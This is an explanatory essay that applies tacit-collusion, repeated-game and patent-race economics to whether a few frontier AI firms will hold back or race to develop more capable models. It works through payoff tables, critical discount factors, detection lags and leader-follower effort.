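# Tacit Coordination or Winner-Take-All Racing Among a Few AI Firms

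## The question and the terms it needs

Tacit coordination and winner-take-all racing are opposite outcomes that economists predict for an industry in which a few firms lead and each watches the others. Under tacit coordination, the firms hold back without any agreement because each expects its rivals to respond to an aggressive move. In a winner-take-all race, they speed up because most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Both predictions are relevant to frontier AI firms, which develop models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four of these firms endorsed slower development in September 2026.

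In late 2026 the frontier AI firms are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other American candidates are Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot mostly rank lower. Arena is a leaderboard built on users' blind votes. In the last week of November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) showed only Google, Meta and Anthropic models in Arena's overall top ten, while OpenAI and Alibaba reached the top ten for front-end coding.

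Suppose that three such firms each have a more capable model nearly ready, and each is considering whether to hold it for six months so that its safety staff can catch up. They have signed no agreement to wait. An economist who studies oligopoly (markets with few sellers) may still expect all three to wait, because each firm can see within a day when a rival releases a model. A firm that released early would have the market to itself only until the other two followed, perhaps a few weeks later, and all three would then release models as fast as they could for years. The few weeks of extra sales would not be worth those years of racing, and each firm can work this out.

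An economist who studies patent races may expect the same delay to collapse. The firm that moves first signs the long contracts and attracts the best researchers, and it may use the new model to build the next one, so that the others never catch up. They cannot undo these advantages by retaliating later. Each firm also knows that the others are tempted to move first, so even a firm that would rather wait has a reason to go early.

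Both economists' logic is sound, but they disagree about how soon the other firms would notice a departure, how much of the gain the first mover would keep, and how many more years the firms will compete.

*Restraint* means developing or releasing more slowly, or spending more on safety, than a firm would if it ignored how rivals will respond later. If a firm postpones a model because the model does not work yet, or because the firm fears lawsuits, the delay is not evidence of restraint, since the firm would have waited even if it ignored those responses. *Racing* means developing as fast as possible whatever rivals do. *Pacing*, a term popularized by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei in September 2026, means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work advances.

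*Tacit coordination* is mutual restraint without an agreement, in which each firm holds back because of how it expects the others to respond. Economists call it tacit collusion when it concerns prices or output. An *explicit agreement* is a promise of restraint that rivals make to one another, in public or in private.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each firm, such that no firm can gain by changing only its own. It may not be good for anyone, and there may be more than one. The *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm gives to profit one period later. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents today. Both impatience and the chance that the rivalry will end lower the discount factor. Suppose a firm would give next year's profit a weight of 0.95 if it were sure of still competing, but thinks there is a 10% chance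 that the rivalry will be over by then. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The oligopoly economist's argument holds only if the discount factor is above a minimum, called the *critical discount factor*.

### Two payoff tables

Game theorists write a decision like the six-month delay as a table of payoffs. To keep the table small, this example has only two firms, A and B, and each either holds back or races. The numbers are invented profits, with A's first in each cell.

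| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A races** | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

When both race, they earn 8 each instead of 10, because both pay for extra chips and staff and neither gains ground on the other. If B waits, A earns 14 by racing and 10 by waiting. If B races, A earns 8 by racing and 4 by waiting. Racing earns A 4 more either way, so A does not have to guess what B will do, and B is in the same position. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is that both race, although each would earn more if both waited.

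We can now add *disaster risk*, the chance that development causes a catastrophe that ends every firm's profits, including the leader's. Suppose the risk is zero if both firms hold back and one-half if either races. (One-half keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate.) Every payoff in a cell where either firm races then falls by half.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 7 |
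| **A races** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

Racing now earns 7 against a rival that holds back, while waiting earns 10. If the rival races, racing is still better, 4 to 2, because the danger is already there and a firm that waits gives up its market without removing the danger. Both firms holding back and both firms racing are therefore equilibria. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the risk of disaster passes 2/7, or about 29 percent, because 14 × (1 − risk) then drops below 10.

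The tables differ sharply in how confident a firm must be that its rival will cooperate before it should cooperate itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the general condition that a firm should cooperate if, given the probability *p* that the other cooperates, its expected payoff is higher from cooperating than from defecting. In the coordination game this means 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above 0.4. In the prisoner's dilemma the condition fails for every value of *p*, including 1.

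The choice of payoff table therefore settles much of the dispute before any reasoning starts. If the firms play the prisoner's dilemma once, the patent-race economist is right by assumption. If they play the coordination game, restraint requires only moderate confidence in the rival, with no threat of punishment. The oligopoly economist can reach a similar result without assuming any disaster risk, by having the firms play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Askell and her co-authors point out that the threat of retaliation lowers the value of betraying a rival today and the promise of reciprocity raises the value of cooperating, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma may resemble a stag hunt.

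*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same division in a fuller model. When disaster risk is low relative to the profit from scaling up, each firm prefers to keep developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

In both tables, the firms earn more when both hold back than when both race. This assumption is also open to doubt, because faster progress may enlarge the market for everyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that favour racing: in a single round, two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each, two who both develop safely get 1 each, and when they differ the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and it poses no dilemma within a single round. Over the whole race, the players earn more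 by both developing safely only if the chance that unsafe development wipes out a player's earnings exceeds about 13 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible may therefore see no coordination failure among AI firms, only firms making more money by going faster.

Public statements reveal little about which payoff table the firms think they are in. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. He answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that. But a firm in the prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, and could say so sincerely while planning to race. The tables differ in whether a firm does better by continuing to race after its rival has stopped. Hassabis's answer comes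 close to addressing that case, though advocating a pause is easier than pausing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement, signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI firms, that every company faces pressure not to slow down on its own. That pressure exists in both tables, since the firm that waits alone always does worst.

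Askell and colleagues warn of three complications that the tables leave out: cooperation comes in degrees, a firm may cut safety spending too far without meaning to, and rivals may not be able to tell whether a firm has cooperated. The tables are also symmetric, while real firms may be in different positions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two rival countries, the leader and the laggard can have different interests. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four cases from that work, including one in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

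### What a firm can hold back

"Slowing down" can refer to at least four decisions. A firm can train its next model later or with less computing power. It can finish a model and withhold it from customers. It can move money and staff from capabilities to safety. Or it can keep its price up instead of undercutting its rivals, which is what most oligopoly theory is about.

A firm may hold back on one of these and compete hard on another, as Anthropic did in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November at 40 dollars per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), down from 50 for the previous version. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next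 model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said the delay had let the company move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, and that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down weakens their competitive position.

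How much restraint lowers disaster risk depends on whether firms slow development or delay release. Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin* that the hazard comes from developing the technology rather than using it. If that is right, a firm that keeps a finished model off the market while training the next one at full speed does little to reduce the danger. If most of the harm would come from misuse by customers, the release date matters far more.

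The right payoff table may also depend on which decision the firms face. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These classifications are the designers' judgments and aren't based on measured profits, but they are plausible, because a lead in capability takes customers from rivals, whereas a safety standard costs a firm little once every other firm has adopted it. Askell and colleagues make the related point that firms can stop competing over how little they spend on safety while still competing in research and development.

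Whether restraint is desirable is a different question from whether it will last. Antitrust law exists largely because buyers pay more and get less when firms hold back from competing on price. A price war hurts the firms but helps their customers, as Askell and colleagues note, and nobody outside the industry should want the firms to escape it. Delaying a better AI model by six months similarly harms the public, because it delays whatever medicine or software the model would have helped to produce. Weaker rivalry may also slow innovation well beyond that model. Even Amodei, arguing for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits that would be lost.

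The case for slowing AI development is that a disaster would harm people who are neither shareholders nor customers of the firms. A delay serves the public when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the value of what it postpones. Firms do not make that comparison if they count only their own lost profits, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes. Left to themselves, such firms have reason to slow dangerous development too little and to limit price competition too much. An arrangement that lets them discuss slowing development may also make it easier for them to limit price competition.

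### Four conditions

Disaster risk helps to decide which table applies. Four further conditions push a small group of firms towards restraint or towards racing:

- The number of firms. Return to the coordination game and suppose that a single racer is enough to bring on the lower payoffs. With two firms, each must think its rival more than 40 percent likely to hold back. With three firms it needs both others to do so, and if they decide independently each must be about 63 percent likely to hold back. With five firms the figure is about 80 percent.

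- Observability, meaning how soon and how accurately firms learn of each other's capabilities and decisions. Rivals can read a price on a website and can see a release on the day it happens. A training run is much harder to see: Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's account of Anthropic's delay, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The time between a rival's change of pace and its discovery by the others is the *detection lag*, and a firm that defects keeps its advantage for at least that long.

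- The prize structure, which is how the gains are divided between the first firm and those behind it, and how long a lead lasts. If the lone racer's profit before disaster risk were 24 instead of 14, it would still expect 12 after the halving, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, and the coordination game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. How close the firms are matters as well, because a short sprint can then change who is first. In early November 2026 one point separated Google's best model from Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index, 60 to 59, by the count of Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*.

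- The time horizon, or how long the firms expect their rivalry to last. Retaliation frightens a firm only if there will be a market in which to suffer it. Askell and colleagues suggest that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once than a repeated one, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate even among firms that see each other perfectly.

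## Repeated-game theory: why fewer firms can hold back more easily

When firms repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma in the first payoff table, holding back can become the more profitable choice. Economists reached this result by first asking how firms could police an agreement to keep prices high, and then finding that firms might not need the agreement.

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, took the first step by assuming that the few sellers in a market want to act together as a monopolist and asking why they often fail. A seller that can secretly cut its price earns more than one that keeps to the agreement, so the group has to detect cheating. Once rivals know of a price cut, they match it, and it is no longer profitable. Secrecy gets harder with every customer who hears the offer. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of noticing each discounted sale, the chance that they notice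 at least one is 63 percent after 100 customers and almost 100 percent after 1,000. Stigler therefore expected collusion to hold against small buyers more often than against large ones.

When rivals cannot see a firm's prices, they have to infer a price cut from lost customers, and some customers always leave by chance. Stigler calculated how many customers a price-cutter could take before rivals would suspect it. In a market of 100 buyers, each with a 90 percent chance of returning to its usual seller, a price-cutter can take from each rival extra sales worth about 6 percent of a firm's average sales. That figure is nearly the same with three sellers as with five, but with five sellers the price-cutter has four rivals to take from instead of two, so its total undetected gain is about 22 percent of average sales instead of 12.

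Stigler assumed that sellers had already agreed on a price. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) showed that sellers in a supergame, a game that the same players repeat, could do without the agreement. Each firm follows a *trigger strategy* in which it holds back until anyone defects, then returns for good to what firms would do in a single round, which in the payoff table is racing. The threat is believable because racing is each firm's best reply once the others race.

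### How patient the firms must be

In the first payoff table, a firm that races while the other waits earns 14 instead of 10, a gain of 4. From then on both race, and it earns 8 a period instead of 10, a loss of 2 each time. With a discount factor of δ, these losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, because δ + δ² + δ³ + … adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The firm does at least as well by holding back if this is at least 4, which requires δ to be at least 2/3. The firm in the earlier example, with a discount factor of about 0.86, would hold back.

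The same reasoning works for any payoffs:

critical discount factor = (profit from defecting − profit from restraint) / (profit from defecting − profit when all race)

A disaster risk too small to turn the game into a stag hunt still makes restraint easier to sustain. If racing by either firm brings a 20 percent risk of disaster, the expected payoff from racing alone falls from 14 to 11.2, and each firm's expected payoff when both race falls from 8 to 6.4. The critical discount factor then falls from 0.67 to 0.25.

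The effect of the number of firms is easiest to see when firms compete on price. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, go through the calculation. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same cost, and buyers all go to the cheapest. If every firm charges the monopoly price, they share a profit of π, and each earns π/*n* in every period. Over time this is worth

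π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/[*n*(1 − δ)].

A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole of π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything afterwards. Undercutting is therefore worth π, and a firm will hold back if π/[*n*(1 − δ)] is at least π. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Extra firms raise this threshold because a defector takes customers from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of the monopoly profit in later periods. With two firms, a defector gains half the market once and loses half in every later period, while with five it gains four-fifths and loses only one-fifth. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the effect is strongest when there are already few firms: a merger from three firms to two lowers the threshold by 25 percent, while one from five to four lowers it by 6 percent.

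The results above depend heavily on the assumption that a slightly lower price wins every customer. In the other standard model, firms choose how much to produce and the market price adjusts. *Collusion and cartels* (Sun, 2016) gives the profits for two such firms with straight-line demand. In suitable units, each earns 1/8 if both limit output and 1/9 if both compete, and a firm that expands alone earns 9/64. The formula above then gives a critical discount factor of 9/17, or about 0.53. For *n* firms, the three profits, in the same order, are 1/(4*n*), 1/(*n* + 1)² and (*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²), and the critical discount factor is (*n* + 1)²/(*n*² + 6*n* + 1).

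| Critical discount factor | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete on price | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Firms compete on quantity | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Firms compete on price, and rivals take four periods to respond | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With two firms, restraint is slightly harder to sustain under quantity competition than under price competition. With three or more, it is easier under quantity competition, and adding firms makes much less difference. A defector among five price-setting firms multiplies its profit by five. Among five quantity-setting firms, the other four still sell their planned quantities, so the defector's profit rises by only 80 percent. The punishment is also milder, since profits later fall 44 percent below their level under restraint instead of to zero, but the smaller gain from defecting outweighs this. An AI firm that trains a better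 model does not usually win every customer at once, so quantity competition may be closer to its situation. If so, going from three frontier firms to five makes restraint harder by less than the price-setting formula suggests.

### Detection lags and end dates

These calculations assume that rivals respond after one period. Suppose they need *L* periods to notice a price cut and answer it. The defector then collects π for *L* periods, which is worth π(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ). Setting this against π/[*n*(1 − δ)], the value of holding back, gives

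δ^*L* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

A firm gives profit *L* periods away a weight of δ^*L*, so this is the earlier condition applied to the date when retaliation starts. Three firms with a four-period lag need a discount factor of at least (2/3)^(1/4), or about 0.90.

The condition also gives the longest detection lag at which firms can sustain restraint. With the earlier example's yearly discount factor of 0.95 × 0.9, three firms could sustain it with a lag of up to 2.6 years, and five with a lag of up to 1.4 years. If the yearly chance that the rivalry ends is 50 percent instead of 10, the limits fall to about six and a half months for three firms and three and a half months for five. A firm that could hide a training run for longer than the limit would gain by starting one. Slow detection is therefore most damaging to restraint when firms expect the rivalry to be short.

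A high enough chance that the game will end can rule out restraint even among firms that see everything their rivals do. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) treats this chance, α, separately from impatience. In its model, *n* price-setting firms can sustain collusion only if they weight the next period's profit at (1 − 1/*n*)/(1 − α) or more. No weight below 1 is high enough once α reaches 1/*n*, which is one-half for two firms, one-third for three and one-fifth for five.

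An end date that everyone knows makes restraint harder still. Suppose the rivalry will last exactly ten periods. In the tenth, every firm races because nobody can retaliate later. Every firm foresees this, so none has a reason to hold back in the ninth either, because its rivals will race in the tenth whatever it does. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to the eighth period and so on back to the first. Sun considers the model without a fixed end more realistic for most industries, because firms do not know when their rivalry will stop. But AI firms might come to expect the same end date if they all thought one of them would gain a permanent lead by a certain year.

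People do not always behave as backward induction predicts. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, cite experiments and anecdotes in which players cooperate in long games with a known end. One explanation is reputation. If a firm thinks its rival might be the kind that holds back until provoked, the rival has a reason to maintain that belief, and both may hold back until near the end. The backward induction argument also depends on racing being the only equilibrium of a single round. In the stag hunt of the second payoff table, both firms can hold back even in the last period, so backward induction does not rule out restraint.

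### When cheating looks like bad luck

A firm that is slow to observe its rivals will still find out eventually whether they cheated, but it may never find out if something other than cheating can produce the same signs. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the problem to playing dice with someone who may have loaded the die. A player who loses 20 of 50 rounds, when 15 would be normal, may only be unlucky. If the losses continue at that rate and reach 400 of 1,000, the player has good reason to leave the game.

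*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses how firms can hold back under this kind of uncertainty. In the model, each firm knows its own output and sees the market price, but the price falls both when a rival secretly produces more and when demand is weak. Ivaldi and colleagues explain the idea with the economist Jean Tirole's simpler version. Two firms see only their own prices and sales, and in some periods demand disappears. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it or there were no buyers. If it always assumed bad luck, the rival could undercut it without being punished. So whenever either firm sells nothing, both start a price war for a fixed number of periods and then return to the high price.

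Price wars therefore break out even though neither firm has cheated. They must last long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and the firms have no reason to make them longer. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance in each period that demand disappears, a two-period war is enough. With a 30 percent chance, the war must last four periods, and the firms spend more than half their time in price wars. If the chance is 50 percent or more, no price war is long enough to deter cheating.

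In AI, a rival's new model may be surprisingly good because the rival broke an unspoken understanding and trained it early, or because its researchers had a good idea. If the other firms could not tell which, they would have to treat some good ideas as defections. Each firm also releases only a few major models a year, so its rivals have little evidence to judge from. Firms that had mostly held back could still have an occasional burst of racing, and restraint could still break down after a calm year.

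### Unequal firms, newcomers and breakthroughs

Real rivals differ in cost and quality, and the stronger firm loses less in a price war. Suppose customers will pay up to 100 for a product that costs one firm 40 to make and the other 55. If they split the market equally at a price of 100, the low-cost firm earns 30 per period. If it undercuts its rival, it earns 60 for one period, and in the price war that follows it can still sell to everyone at just under 55 and earn 15 per period. It will hold back only if its discount factor is at least 0.67, while its rival needs 0.50. Giving the low-cost firm a larger share only partly solves the problem, because its rival then gains more by undercutting. The lowest discount factor that works for both firms is 0.57, which requires the low-cost firm to have 57 percent of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to a firm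 with a better product. An AI firm with a clear lead is therefore the hardest to deter, and it may hold back only if it keeps more of the market than the others.

A single impatient firm can also prevent restraint. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two patient firms and a "maverick" that puts less weight on the future. The patient firms can offer the maverick a larger share of the market, but each must keep enough for itself to make restraint worthwhile. If their discount factor is 0.8, each needs 20 percent of the market, and the remaining 60 percent will satisfy the maverick only if its own discount factor is at least 0.4.

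The prospect of new entrants reduces the future profits a firm gives up by undercutting its rivals. If there is a chance *e* in each period that an entrant arrives for that period and drives the price down to cost, two price-setting firms need a discount factor of at least 1/(2 − *e*) to sustain restraint, or 0.67 when *e* is one-half. Market growth makes restraint easier because it raises later profits relative to today's. If the market grows by 50 percent a period and no one enters, the threshold for two firms falls from 0.50 to 0.33. But growing markets also attract entrants, and Vasconcelos, in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, finds that the prospect of entry can completely undermine restraint among the existing firms before the newcomer arrives, even where all the firms could sustain it afterwards. The rapid growth of the AI market therefore favours restraint only if few new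 firms can reach the frontier.

Rapid innovation shortens the expected rivalry. Suppose that in each period there is a chance ρ that one of two firms, each equally likely, makes a breakthrough that drives the other out of the market. The critical discount factor becomes 1/[2(1 − ρ)], which is 0.71 when ρ is 30 percent and reaches 1 when ρ is 50 percent. The value of the breakthrough does not affect this threshold because the model assumes that defecting does not change a firm's chance of making it. That assumption favors restraint in the case of AI, where a firm may race in order to make the breakthrough first, and patent-race theory drops it.

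Regulators have looked for these conditions when judging mergers. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) examines cases in which the European Commission worried that a merger would make tacit collusion likely. The Commission rarely found this danger, and when it did, the market usually had two firms of similar size. These findings reflect the Commission's judgment, which may differ from what the firms did. Still, by the Commission's standards, three unequal AI firms in a fast-changing market would be an unusual candidate for tacit collusion.

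### Restraint is one equilibrium among many

Even if firms pass all these tests, they may still race, because a discount factor above the threshold only makes restraint possible. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version of the *folk theorem*, which says that if the players are patient enough, almost any set of payoffs that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others can force on it can arise in equilibrium (with more than two players, a further technical condition must hold). The equilibria include full restraint, a mild slowdown, and arrangements in which one firm gains much more than another. Racing in every period is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rivals to race whatever it does has no reason to wait. Ivaldi and colleagues accept that theory cannot settle which of these an industry will reach.

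The threat of punishment that sustains restraint may also be weaker than it looks. After a defection in the first payoff table, both firms earn 8 by carrying out the punishment and could earn 10 by making peace. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk after a defection may call off a punishment that hurts the punisher too, which limits how much cooperation they can sustain. A firm that expects forgiveness has less reason to hold back. Disaster risk makes the problem worse, because firms that punish a rival by racing risk the catastrophe they were trying to avoid.

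### From price to pace

The theory concerns prices and quantities, so applying it to the pace of AI development requires further assumptions. A slower pace must raise the firms' joint profits, as a higher price does, and the firms must share an idea of what counts as restraint. Ivaldi and colleagues note that even in ordinary markets with varied products, a firm may not know whether its rivals object only to price cuts or also to quality improvements. AI firms would have to work out, without discussing it, whether a larger training run, a cheaper model, or an upgrade to an old model breaks the understanding.

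Retaliation must also be quick and damaging. A shop can match a price cut overnight, but an AI firm that sees a rival pull ahead may need months to get chips and train its own model. The *L* in the formula includes all of that time, so spotting a rival's release the same day shortens only part of the lag. Firms that compete in several markets may be able to retaliate faster in another one. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms are alone in one market and face a third competitor in another. The threat of losing profits in the first market helps them hold back in the second, where the critical discount factor falls from 0.67 to 0.60. An AI firm could similarly respond to a rival's early training run by cutting prices, provided the rival cares enough about the lost sales.

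The hardest assumption to meet is that firms can reverse the effects of speeding up. Firms can raise prices again after a price war, but a capability remains once it has been developed. The closest case in the older literature is building factories. Ivaldi and colleagues report an analysis by the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn in which firms cannot collude on capacity at all if demand is constant and factories never wear out, because once one firm has built first, its rivals can only adapt. If demand grows or factories wear out, firms build repeatedly, and rivals can retaliate by building first the next time. Ivaldi and colleagues call collusion on research and development "very unlikely" because rivals cannot easily see each other's projects, and results are uncertain and slow to arrive. They support this judgment with only a short paragraph and no model, but both difficulties apply to AI.

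A trained model loses value quickly because customers move to better models as they appear. A firm that jumps ahead therefore has to defend its lead within months, and its rivals get another chance to respond. The knowledge gained in building the model lasts longer. If it also helps the leader build the next model sooner, each round starts with the rivals further behind and less able to inflict the punishment that restraint depends on.

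## Patent-race and contest theory: why a large prize makes close rivals speed up

Patent-race theory is about rivalries in which the first firm to finish wins a prize the others cannot take back. Economists developed it around 1980 to study firms seeking a patent on the same invention, where the winner gets a legal monopoly and the losers get nothing for their research. Contest theory is a less detailed account of how much competitors will spend to win a prize if the losers cannot recover what they spent. In both theories, a larger prize makes evenly matched rivals work harder. The effect of adding another rival is less clear.

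### Races without memory

In the simplest patent race, research resembles rolling a die until someone gets a six. A firm can pay to roll more often, but its earlier rolls do not improve its chances on the next one. If a firm puts in effort at rate *x*, its chance of succeeding within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*xt*). Its chance of being first equals its share of all the firms' effort, and the expected wait for the first discovery is 1/*X*, where *X* is their total effort.

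Economists disagreed about how the firms pay. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for its whole research effort at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply with the same main title, assumed that each firm pays as it goes and stops when anyone succeeds. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives both models in the same notation. With a prize *V*, a discount rate *r* and a cost *c*(*x*) of working at rate *x*, a firm's expected profit is

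*xV*/(*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*) if it pays at the start, and

[*xV* − *c*(*x*)]/(*r* + *X*) if it pays until someone wins.

This small difference reverses the effect of adding rivals. The table gives the equilibrium for a prize of 1, a cost of *x*²/2, and patient firms (*r* close to zero).

| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's effort, paying at the start | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
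| Each firm's effort, paying until someone wins | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Each firm's expected spending, paying at the start | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Each firm's expected spending, paying until someone wins | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

When firms pay at the start, another rival makes any given effort less likely to win, so each firm spends less. When they pay as they go, each firm speeds up until the cost of going slightly faster equals the prize minus the value of still being in the race. A firm subtracts that value because winning ends its place in the race. The value falls from 0.33 with two firms to 0.11 with five, so a firm with more rivals gains more by finishing now.

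Vickers warns against treating the two results as direct opposites, since one concerns a single payment and the other a rate of spending. In Lee and Wilde's model, rivals make each firm spend faster but also end the race sooner, and in the table each firm's expected spending falls in both models. Having more firms also brings the discovery sooner in both models. Going from two firms to five cuts the expected wait by half if firms pay at the start and by 70 percent if they pay as they go.

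Vickers also tried combining the two kinds of cost, so that firms buy laboratories at the start and pay researchers until someone wins. He could not establish whether more rivals would raise or lower each firm's effort. An AI firm has both kinds of cost, in its data centres and its payroll, so we cannot tell from these models whether a fourth frontier firm would make each of the other three speed up.

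A more basic limitation is that, in these models, a firm that has worked for ten years without success has the same chance of succeeding tomorrow as one that started today and works at the same rate. No firm can be ahead, and Vickers concludes that these are "not really models of races at all".

### Level rivals and clear leaders

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) first models a race in which a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its past research. The prize is too small for two firms to make money if both keep going until one wins. If one firm starts slightly earlier, its rival drops out at once, even though the outcome depends partly on luck and the rival would have had almost as good a chance of winning.

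The follower drops out because it expects to have to quit later anyway, and quitting now saves money. If both firms continued, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience for staying in to be profitable even against a competitor. From then on the leader would never quit, so the follower would have to. Even a tiny lead is enough to cause this, provided the follower has no way to overtake.

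Overtaking can happen when research has stages. A trailing firm may have a lucky breakthrough, finish the first stage early, and become the favourite. Overtaking can also happen when firms cannot see each other's current work, because a follower can then catch up before the leader reacts. Fudenberg and colleagues model this second case as a race over a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Each firm learns what its rival did only after the period ends.

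Suppose the prize is 13 and taking two steps in one period costs 2. If the firms are level with six steps to go, both take two steps in every period until the end. Each spends 6, slightly less than the 6.5 it expects to win from an even chance at the prize. Together they spend 12 to win 13, although one firm alone could have covered the same distance for less than 6. If the prize doubles to 26, level firms start taking two steps per period when they are twelve steps from the end instead of six.

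A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes runs to catch up, so the leader also has to run some of the time. A firm two or more steps behind quits, and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace of one step per period.

Faster observation narrows the gap at which a follower will keep competing. If firms learn of each other's moves after half a period, a follower stays in only if it is within half a step of the leader. As this delay approaches zero, any lead ends the competition, but firms that are exactly level still race at full speed. In a repeated game, quick detection helps level rivals hold back, but this race has no later period in which to punish the winner.

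Firms may also be able to keep their progress secret throughout a race. *Preemption Games with Private Information* analyses races in which each firm's progress is random and hidden from its rivals. It finds that stronger patent rights, which make winning more valuable, do not necessarily lead firms to disclose more of their innovations. A bigger prize could therefore increase the pressure to race without making the race easier to see.

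Vickers and the economist Christopher Harris published a model in 1985 of a race in which two firms take turns moving and each sees everything the other has done. Who is ahead depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is, and how efficiently it turns money into progress, as well as how far it has to go. A firm further from the finish can make its rival give up if it wants the prize enough to outspend any effort the rival could profitably make. Once one firm is far enough ahead in this sense, it proceeds as if it had no competitor. If neither firm is that far ahead, the one that moves first makes a single jump large enough to get there, and the other gives up.

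### How effort changes with the gap

In the models where one side gives up completely, the firms face little or no uncertainty about how fast effort turns into progress. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added this uncertainty and found that the follower keeps trying, though less hard than the leader, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. In his thesis, Vickers works through a simple version like a tug of war, in which the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize. The table gives each firm's effort as a fraction of its effort when the two are level.

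| Lead, in stages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Follower's effort | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Chance that the leader completes the next stage | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

The follower slows down because it would have to win several stages in a row to benefit from its effort, and the leader then slows down in response. When the lead is three stages, their combined effort is about 7 percent of what it was when they were level. The leader slows down this way because these firms do not discount the future, so the rival is its only reason to hurry. A leader that also valued getting the prize sooner would work at least as fast as it would without a rival.

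Vickers's second version is closer to an ordinary race, since the first firm to complete a fixed number of stages wins. When both firms have one stage left, each works at a rate of 0.67 times the prize. If one firm has two stages left instead, the leader's rate is 0.38 and the follower's is 0.25, and the leader has about an 80 percent chance of winning. If the follower has three stages left, the leader's rate is 0.17 and the follower's is 0.07. The gap between the firms can affect effort more than the distance to the finish does. A leader with two stages left and a rival one stage behind works at 0.31, nearly twice the rate of a leader with one stage left and a rival two stages behind.

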